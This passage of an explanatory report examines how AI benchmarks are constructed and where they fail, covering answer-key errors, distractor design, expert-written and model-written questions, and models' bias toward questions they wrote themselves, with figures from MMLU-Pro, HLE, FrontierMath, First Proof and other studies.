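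Experts also disagree about such cases. For *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a test of what models know about UK public health guidance, two experts reviewed 150 model-written multiple-choice questions. They found it hard to decide how much ambiguity was acceptable and how different the distractors had to be from the answer. They agreed on 81% of the questions, but Cohen's kappa, which like Krippendorff's alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.39. These two figures imply that the experts would have agreed on about 69% of the questions by chance. A third expert helped settle the disagreements.

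*SuperGPQA* remedied "which statement is correct" questions by changing their form. Students collected several statements, some true and some false, and numbered them. The options were combinations of these numbers, such as "1 and 3" or "2 and 4". Four statements are enough for ten options, so checking an item requires knowing four facts instead of judging nine distractors. Only one combination can be the full list of true statements, so the item can't have two right answers.

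A question made up of several statements can still have a wrong key if the verdict on any one of them is wrong. A sample item about dance has four statements, and its key says that only the third and fourth are true. The third places the creation of the ballet *Sylvia* in 1871, during the Paris Commune. This appears to be false, because *Sylvia* premiered in 1876 and Léo Delibes wrote the music shortly before that. If the other verdicts are right, the correct answer is "4" alone, which is also among the options, and a model that chose it would lose the point.

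### What more options do to an item

Suppose that each distractor has the same chance p of being accidentally correct, and that these accidents are independent. An item with k distractors is sound only if all k of them are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one distractor spoils the item is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance that one distractor is correct | Spoiled items with 3 distractors | Spoiled items with 9 distractors |
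|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 37.0% |

Going from four options to ten lowers the expected score for blind guessing from 25% to 10%, but it also adds distractors that could be faulty. At *SuperGPQA*'s average number of options, an error rate of 1% per distractor would spoil about 2,200 of the 26,529 items if inspection caught none of the errors.

Whether the extra options are worthwhile depends on how good the models are. A model that knows the answers to half the questions and guesses the rest scores 62.5% with four options and 55% with ten, so the extra options remove 7.5 points of luck. For a model that knows 95% of the answers, they remove only 0.75 points. Spoiled items affect the stronger model more. If a model that knows the subject chooses equally often between two right answers, it loses half of the spoiled items that it should have got.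 With p at 1%, the weaker model then loses 1.4 points of deserved credit and the stronger one loses 2.7, which is more than the 0.75 points of luck it loses.

Ten options therefore make most sense for a new benchmark on which models still guess a lot, and less sense as scores approach the maximum. Better checking can also strengthen the case for ten options, since at p = 0.1% the damage is small for every model.

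### Expanding MMLU from four options to ten

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-Pro* from the harder part of MMLU, plus questions from an exercise website and two collections of university-level problems, TheoremQA and SciBench. They used a language model to add more answer options. The finished benchmark has 12,032 items.

The website's problems came with full solutions. GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model of the time, extracted a short answer from each solution and wrote three distractors. People compared the extracted answers with the solutions, which could catch extraction errors but not mistakes in the solutions themselves. GPT-4-Turbo then expanded the questions from all sources to ten options each.

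Experts checked the answers and removed unsuitable questions. To find distractors that might be correct, Wang and colleagues had a different model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answer the questions, and experts reviewed the suspicious options. Using a second model was sensible because a model may not recognise its own mistakes. But the instructions asked for a single answer, so when a question had two right answers and Gemini picked the official one, that attempt did not help find the other.

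The table shows the faults that the review found, along with the number of items that each source contributed to the final benchmark.

| Source | Final items | Incorrect keys | Correct options marked as wrong | Bad questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6,810 | 350 | 1,953 | 385 |
| Exercise website | 4,083 | 483 | 293 | 862 |
| TheoremQA | 598 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| SciBench | 541 | 11 | 15 | 15 |

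For MMLU, the review found that correct options marked as wrong were more than five times as common as incorrect answer keys. According to Wang and colleagues, most of these options were distractors that the model had generated. TheoremQA and SciBench had very few such options, even relative to their size. Their answers are mostly numbers, while MMLU includes law, philosophy and history, where distractors are statements. The sources differ in other ways too, but the pattern fits what the *SuperGPQA* team found with its statement questions.

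The exercise website had the most incorrect answer keys and bad questions, although it supplied fewer final items than MMLU. Wang and colleagues attribute the incorrect keys to flawed or incomplete answer extraction. Given the experience with *SuperGPQA*, some of the website's own solutions may also have been wrong. Any remaining errors would matter most in engineering, where 93% of the items came from that site.

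The experts removed options that were marked wrong but were actually correct, and kept the rest of the item. Afterwards, 83% of the items had ten options, and the average was 9.47. If all items started with ten, the shortened ones lost about three options each, so the errors were not independent, although the formula assumes they are. If a question is vague enough for one distractor to be defensible, several others probably are too. Errors that cluster spoil fewer items than the formula predicts for the same average error rate. Here, 5.9% of the distractors were missing. If these errors had been independent, about 42% of the items would have lost at least one distractor, instead of 17%.

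The review missed some errors. Expert annotators examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes on the finished benchmark and attributed 2% of them to errors in the key. That sample excludes cases where GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer as the key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that later benchmarks had copied faulty keys from MMLU-Pro unchanged.

### Borrowed options and negative questions

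A benchmark maker can avoid generated text by borrowing distractors from other questions. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) did this for 12,000 Turkish questions with five options each. For every question, software collected up to 100 options from other questions in the same section, and a language model chose five of them. The model could not write new options or reject all the candidates if they were poor.

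On 981 questions that also appear in an earlier Turkish benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 93.7% with the original five options and 83.1% with ten. Fewer lucky guesses would explain only about 0.8 points of that drop. The model chose a borrowed option on 102 of the 115 questions that it got right with five options and wrong with ten.

The lower scores alone don't show that this is a good way to make a test harder. Bayram found that the drop was 24.4 points for questions with negative wording and 5.9 points for the others. An option that is wrong in one question can be right in another, especially when the wording is negative. For example, if a question asked which animal is not a mammal, an option borrowed from a question about birds would very likely be a second right answer.

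Two reviewers then examined 200 of the expanded questions. One found both the key and a borrowed option defensible in 15.6% of cases and the other in 6.3%, after adjustment for the large number of negative questions in the sample. By the formula above, these rates correspond to a 3.3% and a 1.3% chance that each of the five borrowed options is correct. The second reviewer's rate may be too low, because that reviewer's records left 25 questions unresolved. Neither reviewer was an expert in all the subjects, they saw each other's answers when correcting their records, and Bayram could not establish whether they had used AI. Scores may also have dropped partly because the order of the options changed along with their number.

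Bayram recommends adding fewer than five options, or rejecting the question, when there aren't enough options that are verifiably wrong. *SuperGPQA*'s rules already allowed four to ten options, though they encouraged annotators to aim for the top of the range.

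## Original questions written by experts

A language model may already have seen the answers to borrowed questions, such as those in *SuperGPQA*. Original questions avoid this risk, but experts have to write them. HLE found its question writers through an open call with prizes. Epoch AI, a research institute, commissioned mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems.

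### An open call with prizes

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed to HLE. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, but anyone could submit a question. Their affiliations include Stanford and Oxford, as well as a high school, a beekeeping consultancy and a dance school. The dance school fits the benchmark's content, since classical ballet is one of its fifty most common subjects.

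Questions for Humanity's Last Exam had to be original or combine published information in a non-trivial way, and authors could draw on their own unpublished research. The organisers banned open-ended questions, matters of interpretation and anything about weapons of mass destruction. They asked for names and institutions so that authors would be accountable for their answers. Multiple-choice questions needed at least five options, but about three quarters of the final questions have no options, so they can't contain a wrong option that is accidentally correct or surface cues in the options. *Some Notes on Humanity's Last Exam*, by someone who submitted two questions on materials science, describes the problem of surface cues.

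The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. At least 1,950 of the 2,500 public questions won no prize. But everyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper, which later appeared in *Nature*, and many academics would value co-authorship more than $500.

Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* describes an economist's experience of contributing questions. Contributors first tried their questions on several leading models, which the economist found harder to stump than the free ones. Often a question stumped several models but not all of them, and the models had little trouble even with deliberately tricky tables of regression results.

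The economist's son then suggested hyperfactorials. The hyperfactorial of n is 1¹ × 2² × 3³ × … × nⁿ, which is 108 for n = 3 and 86,400,000 for n = 5. They found fairly small numbers for which every model gave a wrong answer, but the reviewers rejected the question as too simple. The rules excluded simple trick questions, straightforward calculations and anything that ordinary people could easily answer, even if every model failed. One question that the reviewers did accept came with a note from the economist explaining why it was not too simple.

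### Coaching academics to write exam questions

Many experts have never written an automatically graded question about their subject, so HLE's first review round was mainly meant to help them improve their drafts. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field scored each question from 0 to 5 and sent comments to its author, who could revise it. A review took an estimated three to five minutes, and reviewers did not have to confirm answers that would take more than five minutes to work out.

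The instructions to reviewers are a good guide to the mistakes academics make when writing questions. Questions that asked for a proof or an explanation usually scored 0, because there was no short answer to grade. Questions about law needed a date, such as "as of 2024". In psychology and philosophy, reviewers looked for a book, paper or standard theory in the rationale. Question writers had to explain unusual jargon and round numerical answers to two or three decimal places. Reviewers also fixed badly formatted formulas and asked for text instead of images where possible. The organisers noticed that these repairs often helped models answer correctly, so some drafts had apparently been difficult only because they were hard to read.

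In the trial by Nangia and colleagues, expert feedback made crowd workers' questions harder but also more open to dispute. HLE's reviewers put more emphasis on clarity, but when the organisers audited a sample of 300 questions, they still found open-ended formats and answers that depended on rounded numbers. They also treated a low acceptance rate for a question's author as a warning sign. The organisers then searched the rest of the benchmark for similar questions and removed or revised them.

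### Commissioned mathematics problems

For FrontierMath, Epoch AI worked with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. Every answer is a whole number or another mathematical object that a program can check, and must be "guessproof", meaning that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing it. HLE gave its question writers more freedom. One of its sample questions asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and a model could easily guess the right number.

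The hardest part of FrontierMath, Tier 4, followed in 2025. Scientific American reported that its contributors signed a nondisclosure agreement and communicated only through the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary email and learn the problems. They earned $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. Epoch AI also held a two-day symposium, for which each participant had to prepare a problem about a technique from their own research and discuss it with colleagues in neighbouring fields.

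Expert reviewers checked the original FrontierMath problems for errors and ambiguity. Second reviews of a random sample then suggested that about 1 in 20 problems still needed correction, which turned out to be far too optimistic. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a review with AI assistance had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026. In June, Epoch AI released a corrected version, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. The published counts give this breakdown:

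| Part | Problems before the review | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (undergraduate to advanced graduate level) | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (research level) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

The early estimate came from a smaller version of the benchmark, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. A reviewer can't easily repeat several days of work, and may make the same mistake as the author when following the author's solution. The guessproof format probably adds to the problem, because a long number looks just as plausible with one wrong digit. Epoch AI repaired 135 of the 147 faulty problems, which suggests that the mathematical ideas were usually sound and the mistakes were in the wording or calculation.

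### What experts do well and badly

One of HLE's sample questions shows what a good author can do. It is about graphs, networks of points joined by edges. In simplified form, two tokens sit at the two ends of an edge. At each step, a randomly chosen token jumps to a random neighbour of the other token's point. The solver must identify the class of graphs for which every possible placement becomes equally likely in the long run.

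The answer is connected graphs that are not bipartite. In a bipartite graph, the points form two groups and every edge runs from one group to the other. A token therefore always lands in the group where it started, and half of the placements never occur. If the graph is not connected, the tokens cannot leave the piece they start in. Each of the four distractors allows one of these two obstacles. The most tempting is connected graphs in which every point has three edges, which include some bipartite graphs, such as the one formed by the corners and edges of a cube. Unlike the options in *SuperGPQA*'s radio question, these distractors cannot be eliminated without understanding the problem.

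Experts are worse at noticing what they have left out, because their colleagues share the same conventions. Suppose a physicist asks how many seconds a stone takes to fall 20 metres, to three decimal places. The answer is 2.020 if gravity is 9.80 m/s² and 2.019 if it is 9.81, and an automatic grader may accept only one. Another HLE sample asks for the closed syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew. Its author avoided this problem by naming the pronunciation tradition and four scholars who study it. But the question refers to the "latest research" without a date, so a new publication could make the answer key wrong.

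Multiple-choice questions about current research have a related weakness. Phan and colleagues explain that a question at the frontier of a field may have no settled answer, so researchers sometimes wanted the most plausible of the options. A reader who takes such a question literally may conclude that all of the options are wrong. Medical exams often work this way too, but the question has to include an instruction to choose the best option. HLE's own reviewers had instructions to insist on a single, objectively correct answer.

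Questions that rest on an author's own experiments are the hardest to check. If a chemist reports a different product from the one the literature predicts, a reviewer cannot tell whether the result is a discovery or a mistake. Phan and colleagues defend deliberately including such questions on the grounds that they test knowledge not readily available on the internet. They add that reviewers sometimes doubted an answer until a colleague found the evidence, in one case in a decades-old paper.

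This is a good argument for using several reviewers, but it doesn't help when there is no paper to find. It is also hard to reconcile with the organisers' description of HLE's solutions as "easily verifiable". The lack of a paper matters less for unpublished mathematics, since a proof contains the evidence a reviewer needs. An experimental scientist could partly make up for it by submitting the data with the question.

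### Do rewards produce trick questions?

Some HLE questions look like attempts to trick models. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, a forum commenter, Metacelsus, accused HLE's authors of writing "gotchas" instead of deep questions. The example was a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key is oganesson, an artificial element whose atoms decay within about a thousandth of a second. Oganesson is in the same column of the periodic table as the noble gases, but chemists expect it to be solid at room temperature and fairly reactive, so a chemist could reasonably answer radon instead.

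Phan and colleagues warned that a question can stump models without testing advanced knowledge, and reviewers in the second round had a separate category for easy questions that models got wrong. Co-authorship probably tempted contributors to submit such questions more than the prizes did. The organisers awarded prizes to the questions they considered best, but co-authorship took only one accepted question, and a contributor could keep trying ideas until one stumped the models, as the economist and his or her son did with hyperfactorials.

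FrontierMath offers a rough comparison, because payment for writing Tier 4 problems depended directly on a model failing to solve them. Errors were no more common in Tier 4 than in the lower tiers, but Epoch AI had to remove 14% of the Tier 4 problems, compared with less than 2% of the others. The higher removal rate could be due to Tier 4's greater difficulty. The people who wrote the lower tiers also knew that their problems would be used to test AI, so they had some of the same incentive.

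The rewards may well have encouraged questions like the one about oganesson, but they are a poor explanation for the errors in over 40% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, most of which Epoch AI could repair. A simpler explanation is that authors make mistakes because very hard problems are difficult for them too.

### Can experts still defeat current models?

In November 2024, none of the six models that Epoch AI tested solved more than 2% of FrontierMath. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% of Tier 4 problems in a single run and 17% over two runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Digital Applied's company blog post *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on the corrected Tier 4 by June 2026. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of the solutions, but this does not seem to explain GPT-5 Pro's results, since five of the eight Tier 4 problems it solved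 were among the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI.

Requiring a short answer makes questions harder to write. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, by someone who has helped select problems for mathematics competitions, says it is surprisingly hard to write a creative problem whose answer is a number.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, requires proofs instead. For its first round, in February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research (*First Proof*, 2026). They had already solved all ten, but the solutions had never appeared online. Eight of the ten are about whether something is true, possible or necessary, so a model that only had to answer yes or no could get about half of those right by guessing. A proof is much harder to guess, but an expert has to read it.

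The mathematicians allowed longer solutions in each round, and the AI systems still solved more of the problems:

| Round | Maximum length of the human proof | Problems solved by the best system | Problems solved by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | about 5 pages | no formal grading | at least 6 of 10 |
| June 2026 | 8 pages | 6 or 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

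The first result is the least certain. The Harvard Mathematics Department reported that some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and that it was sometimes unclear how much people had helped the models. For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 experts to grade the proofs.

To choose the problems for *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested candidates on several leading models in late April, with a limit of 30 minutes. The models solved none of the ten problems they selected. About five weeks later, stronger systems with up to 24 hours solved seven of the ten. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar one. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reported that on another problem a system carried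 out a strategy that the human authors had thought of but found too tedious. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

In the October round, the best system was ProofCouncil, software that has several models work on a problem together. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven of the ten problems for a total of $36, according to First Proof (2026). Graders could now give negative marks for wrong proofs, to encourage systems to say when they could not solve a problem. Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems and solved three, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

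Experts can therefore still write questions that a leading model fails, at least on its first attempt. But even proofs from unpublished research were not too hard for all the systems in October, and closed-answer questions restrict what an author can ask. The supply of suitable questions is also limited. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few a year. At three a year each, a benchmark the size of HLE would take more than 800 mathematicians a year to write. There is less evidence about other subjects, where an author may know something that a model could not work out by reasoning, but reviewers find questions that depend on such knowledge the hardest to check.

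Problems that nobody has solved are still much harder for models. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five models on 68 open problems, which Bloom chose from a collection of 652 for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others solved none. A different OpenAI model had a higher success rate on a broader selection of problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reported that OpenAI had released full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems.

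An expert who poses an open problem cannot supply an answer key, so the benchmark needs another way to check solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom required proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a separate set of open problems. A program tests each proposed solution to these problems, and a mathematician must confirm it before Epoch AI adds it to the main results.

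## Questions written by language models

Mathematicians may produce only a few suitable research questions a year, while a language model can write hundreds of exam questions in an hour. A benchmark maker who uses a model's questions still has to check whether they are hard enough for other models and whether the answer keys are right.

There are three main ways to get questions from a model. The simplest is to show it a human question and ask for a variation. In *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) asked for more complex versions of existing school mathematics word problems. Of 100 generated problems, 34 had faults such as vague wording or a wrong answer, and the leading models they tested still scored over 80%. A model can also write questions about a text that contains the answers, as SciQ's crowd workers did with textbook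 paragraphs. The most elaborate method is to build a hard problem from simple parts and check each part separately.

### Model-written versions of two reading tests

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) recreated DROP and CondaQA, two tests that crowd workers wrote. Both use questions about Wikipedia passages. DROP requires operations such as counting, subtraction or sorting on facts from the passage. CondaQA tests understanding of what a negated statement implies. For example, if a fire destroyed everything a man owned except his guitar and his car, a question may be whether he could still use the guitar.

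CondaQA tests each question on four passages: the original, which contains a negation, a paraphrase, a version without the negation, and a version in which the negation applies to something else. A model that answers correctly for all four has probably understood the passage.

Gill and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to write questions, and one of them judged whether each question followed the original guidelines. The instructions written for crowd workers produced few valid questions. New prompts did no better at first, with 37.5% valid for CondaQA and 25% for DROP in samples of 16. The team then had the model write eight questions per passage and kept the first one that passed all the automatic checks. In larger final samples, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid. Adding a list of reasoning types with examples to the prompt helped with DROP but made the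 CondaQA questions much worse.

Sixteen language-processing researchers and doctoral students then compared the model's questions with the human ones. They considered 64.5% of the model's CondaQA questions valid and 58.1% of the human ones. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. With only 63 pairs, the gaps amount to two questions for CondaQA and one for DROP. The model's questions therefore looked about as good as the originals.

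But the generated questions were easier. For this comparison, Gill and colleagues used only valid generated questions on which at least two of three human annotators gave the same answer. The table gives accuracy for CondaQA and, for DROP, a score based on how many words the model's answer shares with the answer key.

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, model-written | DROP, human-written | DROP, model-written |
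|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the model-written questions, by 0.4 to 14.3 points on CondaQA and by 16.6 to 24.1 points on DROP. On whole CondaQA bundles, the three OpenAI models again did better on the model-written version, but Llama fell from 51.2% to 36.4% and Qwen from 39.5% to 38.6%. These percentages are consistent with samples of only 43 or 44 bundles, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence.

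The order of the models also changed. GPT-4o came last on the human-written CondaQA questions and first on the generated ones. Changing the order is a more serious fault than low difficulty, since people often use benchmarks to choose between models.

The DROP gap probably exaggerates the effect. The original DROP includes only questions that an older program, BiDAF, got wrong, while Gill and colleagues used no such filter. Their sample of human questions was also unusually hard. On a larger set of original DROP questions, o3-mini scored 84.3 and Llama 70.9, which would reduce their gaps to 6.6 and 3.7 points. The CondaQA sample was not unusually hard, since both models scored about the same on it as on a larger set of CondaQA questions.

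### Building hard problems from easy ones

If a model writes a hard problem and then solves it, the problem cannot be too hard for that model. Patel and colleagues therefore designed a system, CHASE, that starts with an easy problem whose answer is known and makes it harder in small steps. For the mathematics version, they took 2,300 school-level word problems from existing collections and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write the harder versions.

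1. The author model receives a problem whose answer is, say, that Jack has 4 pens.
2. It writes a continuation that depends on this answer without stating it: Jill has three times as many pens as Jack has now. The new answer is 12.
3. Two other models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, solve the continuation. If either gets a different answer, the system discards it and tries again.
4. The system joins the two texts, keeps only the new question, and uses the result as the start of the next round.

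The finished problems have two to eight steps. A solver that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, gets all eight right only 66% of the time. The checkers never have to solve more than one easy step at a time. Errors in the answer key also accumulate. If 1% of the steps have a wrong answer that the checkers miss, about 7.7% of the eight-step problems will have a wrong key. The checkers also see each continuation separately, so they can overlook an ambiguity that arises only when the texts are joined. Patel and colleagues did not check every problem by hand, and they expect some to be ambiguous or have wrong keys.

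CHASE also has a version with long documents. GPT-4o first writes a question, such as how a tenant can refuse a rent increase, and an answer with several points. It then writes documents in which these points are scattered among the answers to similar but irrelevant questions. GPT-4o-mini checks that the documents contain every point of the answer and that none of the irrelevant material belongs in the answer.

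In the programming version, the author model writes many small functions, then a longer one that uses at least four of them. Software runs the code to see whether it works. The model under test has to write the longer function from a description and find the useful small functions among 100 irrelevant ones.

Patel and colleagues reported that the leading models of the time had an accuracy of 40–60%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the 15 models tested, scored 65.4% on mathematics questions, 63.2% on document questions and 38.2% on programming questions. GPT-4o scored 55.3% on the document questions, which it had written itself.

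CHASE also used a difficulty filter, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the finding that model-written questions are easier. CHASE generated about 1,500 mathematics problems and discarded roughly three quarters of those that GPT-4o-mini could solve, which left 500. If the filter removed about 1,000 problems, GPT-4o-mini, which had written the problems, must have solved about 1,300 of the original 1,500.

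The step-by-step construction did add some difficulty. When Patel and colleagues applied the same filter to the simple variations on human word problems, GPT-4o still solved 88.9% of them, compared with 59.8% of the CHASE problems. Some of that difference could come from incorrect answer keys in CHASE.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Valid questions from a model tend to be easy, but a benchmark maker can get a hard set by combining many steps and discarding most of the questions that models solve. CHASE adds difficulty through length, since its mathematics needs only school arithmetic. This difficulty may not last, because models trained to reason are good at long calculations, as o3-mini's results on *SuperGPQA*'s hard items suggested.

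### Questions from Wikipedia and research papers

*KNIGHT* (Amanlou, Shafiee Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to write four-option questions in history, biology and mathematics from Wikipedia. The model first condensed the articles into a network of facts in which each link connects two things, such as a treaty and the war it ended. It then wrote questions about paths through the network, with longer paths for the harder level. The same model then checked each question against five criteria, including whether it had a single correct answer and whether the sources supported that answer.

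Experts audited 100 questions per subject and level from this system and from simpler systems that used the same model. The table shows the averages of their findings.

| Fault, per 100 questions | Model without sources | Model with Wikipedia passages | Full KNIGHT system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer not supported by the supplied sources | 23.0 | 10.2 | 5.2 |
| Not exactly one correct answer | 13.2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
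| Overlapping options | 6.2 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Repeated question | 15.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 |

The first row is not a fair test of the model without sources, because the experts had no sources to check its answers against. The other rows show that checking helps even when the checker is the same small model that wrote the questions. The network mattered more for difficulty. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, answered almost every question from the two simpler systems but only 66–79% of KNIGHT's harder ones.

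Even so, KNIGHT's questions are too easy for a frontier benchmark. GPT-4o got between 86% and 96% right, depending on the subject and level. Part of the reason may be that KNIGHT starts from Wikipedia, and questions drawn from Wikipedia cover the material that models know best. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) found that models did much worse on Japanese quiz questions when the answer had no Wikipedia article, while people did about equally well either way.

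The 1,180 questions in *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) are based on research papers. Each question shows a drawing of a molecule or reaction, describes an observed effect, and asks which feature of the structure best explains it. GPT-5.1 wrote the questions, but the explanations came from the chemists who had written the papers.

GPT-4o-mini first searched each paper for a passage that linked a structure to an effect. GPT-5.1 then divided the passage into the effect, the feature responsible and the mechanism. It wrote the question from the effect alone, so that the wording could not give away the answer. It wrote the correct option from the feature and the mechanism. The distractors attributed the same effect to other features in the drawing.

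The system extracted 24,302 drawings of molecules and reactions from about 5,000 papers, but it found an adequate explanation for only 1,264 of the drawings, or about 5%. GPT-5.2 then rated the resulting questions and rejected 84.

Eight chemists, five of them faculty members, answered 600 of the accepted questions without seeing the papers. At least five of the eight chose the labelled answer on 94.0% of these questions. This strongly supports most of the labelled answers, though individual chemists agreed with them only 73.3% of the time on average. If each chemist had had a 73.3% chance of agreeing on every question, at least five would have agreed on about 86% of the questions. The disagreements must therefore have been spread more evenly across the questions than chance would produce, perhaps because the chemists had trouble with different specialities. One chemist agreed with 94.1%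 of the labelled answers in his own field.

That leaves 36 questions on which fewer than five chemists chose the official answer. After reading the evidence from the papers, the chemists gave all 600 questions, including those 36, an acceptable average rating. The evidence may have convinced them, or they may have become less critical once they knew the official answer.

The questions are hard for current models too. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 78.6%. Three leading models fell to between 20.5% and 24.5% when the researchers removed the drawings, so the wording alone gave few clues to the answers. GPT-5.1 could write hard questions because people had already supplied the answers. Its task was similar to that of the students in *SuperGPQA*, who reworked material that experts had found.

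### Models' ratings of difficulty

A language model that writes exam questions would be more useful if it could also judge how hard they are. In *QuantumBench*, Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model judges difficulty, using 769 questions about quantum science from university course materials. Three researchers in the field and a version of GPT-5 rated the questions from 1 (trivial) to 5 (challenging). The researchers rated most of them 2 or 3, while the model spread its ratings almost evenly over 2, 3 and 4. Minami and colleagues suspect that long descriptions and many equations led the model to overrate the difficulty of simple questions.

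The experts' ratings also predicted the models' scores imperfectly. Models did worse on the levels the experts considered harder, but their scores did not differ significantly between levels 2 and 3. On one question the experts rated easy, the models averaged only about 29%.

Results for a large reading and writing test were more encouraging. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, GPT-4.1 best predicted the difficulty levels of the test's questions, with a weighted kappa of 0.578 (moderate agreement).

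*Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (An and Wang, 2026) examined the difficulty labels that models give their own questions. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 378 multiple-choice questions for two university data science courses and labelled a third easy, a third medium and a third hard. Students answered 311 of the questions in class, giving 7,888 responses. The rank correlation between a question's label and the share of students who got it wrong was only 0.06.

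Questions labelled hard did have longer texts, longer options and more numbers. The difficulty labels also had a correlation of 0.90 with the type of thinking, from simple recall to analysis, that the model said each question required. Taken alone, the models' own descriptions would have looked convincingly consistent.

The classroom was a weak test of the labels, however. On about 70% of the questions, every student who answered was correct, so there was little variation for any label to predict. The result shows that many questions labelled hard were easy for these students, but harder questions might have produced a higher correlation.

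Difficulty was also a weak point in *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026), where two small models wrote counterparts to about 1,000 real SAT mathematics questions. The models worked from a textbook passage and the topic, skill and difficulty of each original. The same models then graded both sets and gave the new questions slightly higher average marks. But the sets were statistically equivalent on only 9 to 12 of 24 criteria, with gaps in areas such as depth of skill and calibration of difficulty. No students took the questions, so the study cannot show which set was harder.

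Feedback from actual attempts works better than a model's own estimate of difficulty. *AutoSciBench* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises scientific tasks based on a solver's attempts. The revisions made the tasks progressively harder by requiring the solver to re-examine and interpret the data. Larger or more capable models also tend to write substantially harder problems from the same kind of prompt, according to *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026).

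### Do models do better on their own questions?

If a model writes a benchmark, its own score on it may be too high. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven models in *Silencer*. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of all seven, first on questions that the model had written and then on human questions. The difference between the two ratios is the model's bias towards itself. This bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. When the average accuracy is 60%, a bias of 0.103 corresponds to about six percentage points of accuracy.

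The advantage could come from familiar wording, from topics that suit the model, or from wrong answer keys that match its own mistakes. Yuan and colleagues estimated each effect separately. To measure the effect of wrong keys, for example, they had each model write answer keys for human-written questions, then compared its scores under those keys and the human keys. Wrong keys accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. Topic had the next largest effect, and wording had the smallest. The three estimates add up to more than the total bias, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

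This makes the problem easier to deal with, because a benchmark maker can have somebody else check a model's answer keys but cannot easily remove its style. Yuan and colleagues also combined questions from several models and had the models rephrase one another's questions and compare their answers. The correlation between model scores on the generated and human benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

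*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each ranked itself first when it wrote the texts to be translated and graded the translations. Most of the source languages were ones that models handle poorly, such as Bemba and Aymara. Each model's bias toward itself was smaller when an independent program did the grading. Exam questions with a fixed answer key don't need a model to grade them, so the smaller bias is more relevant here.

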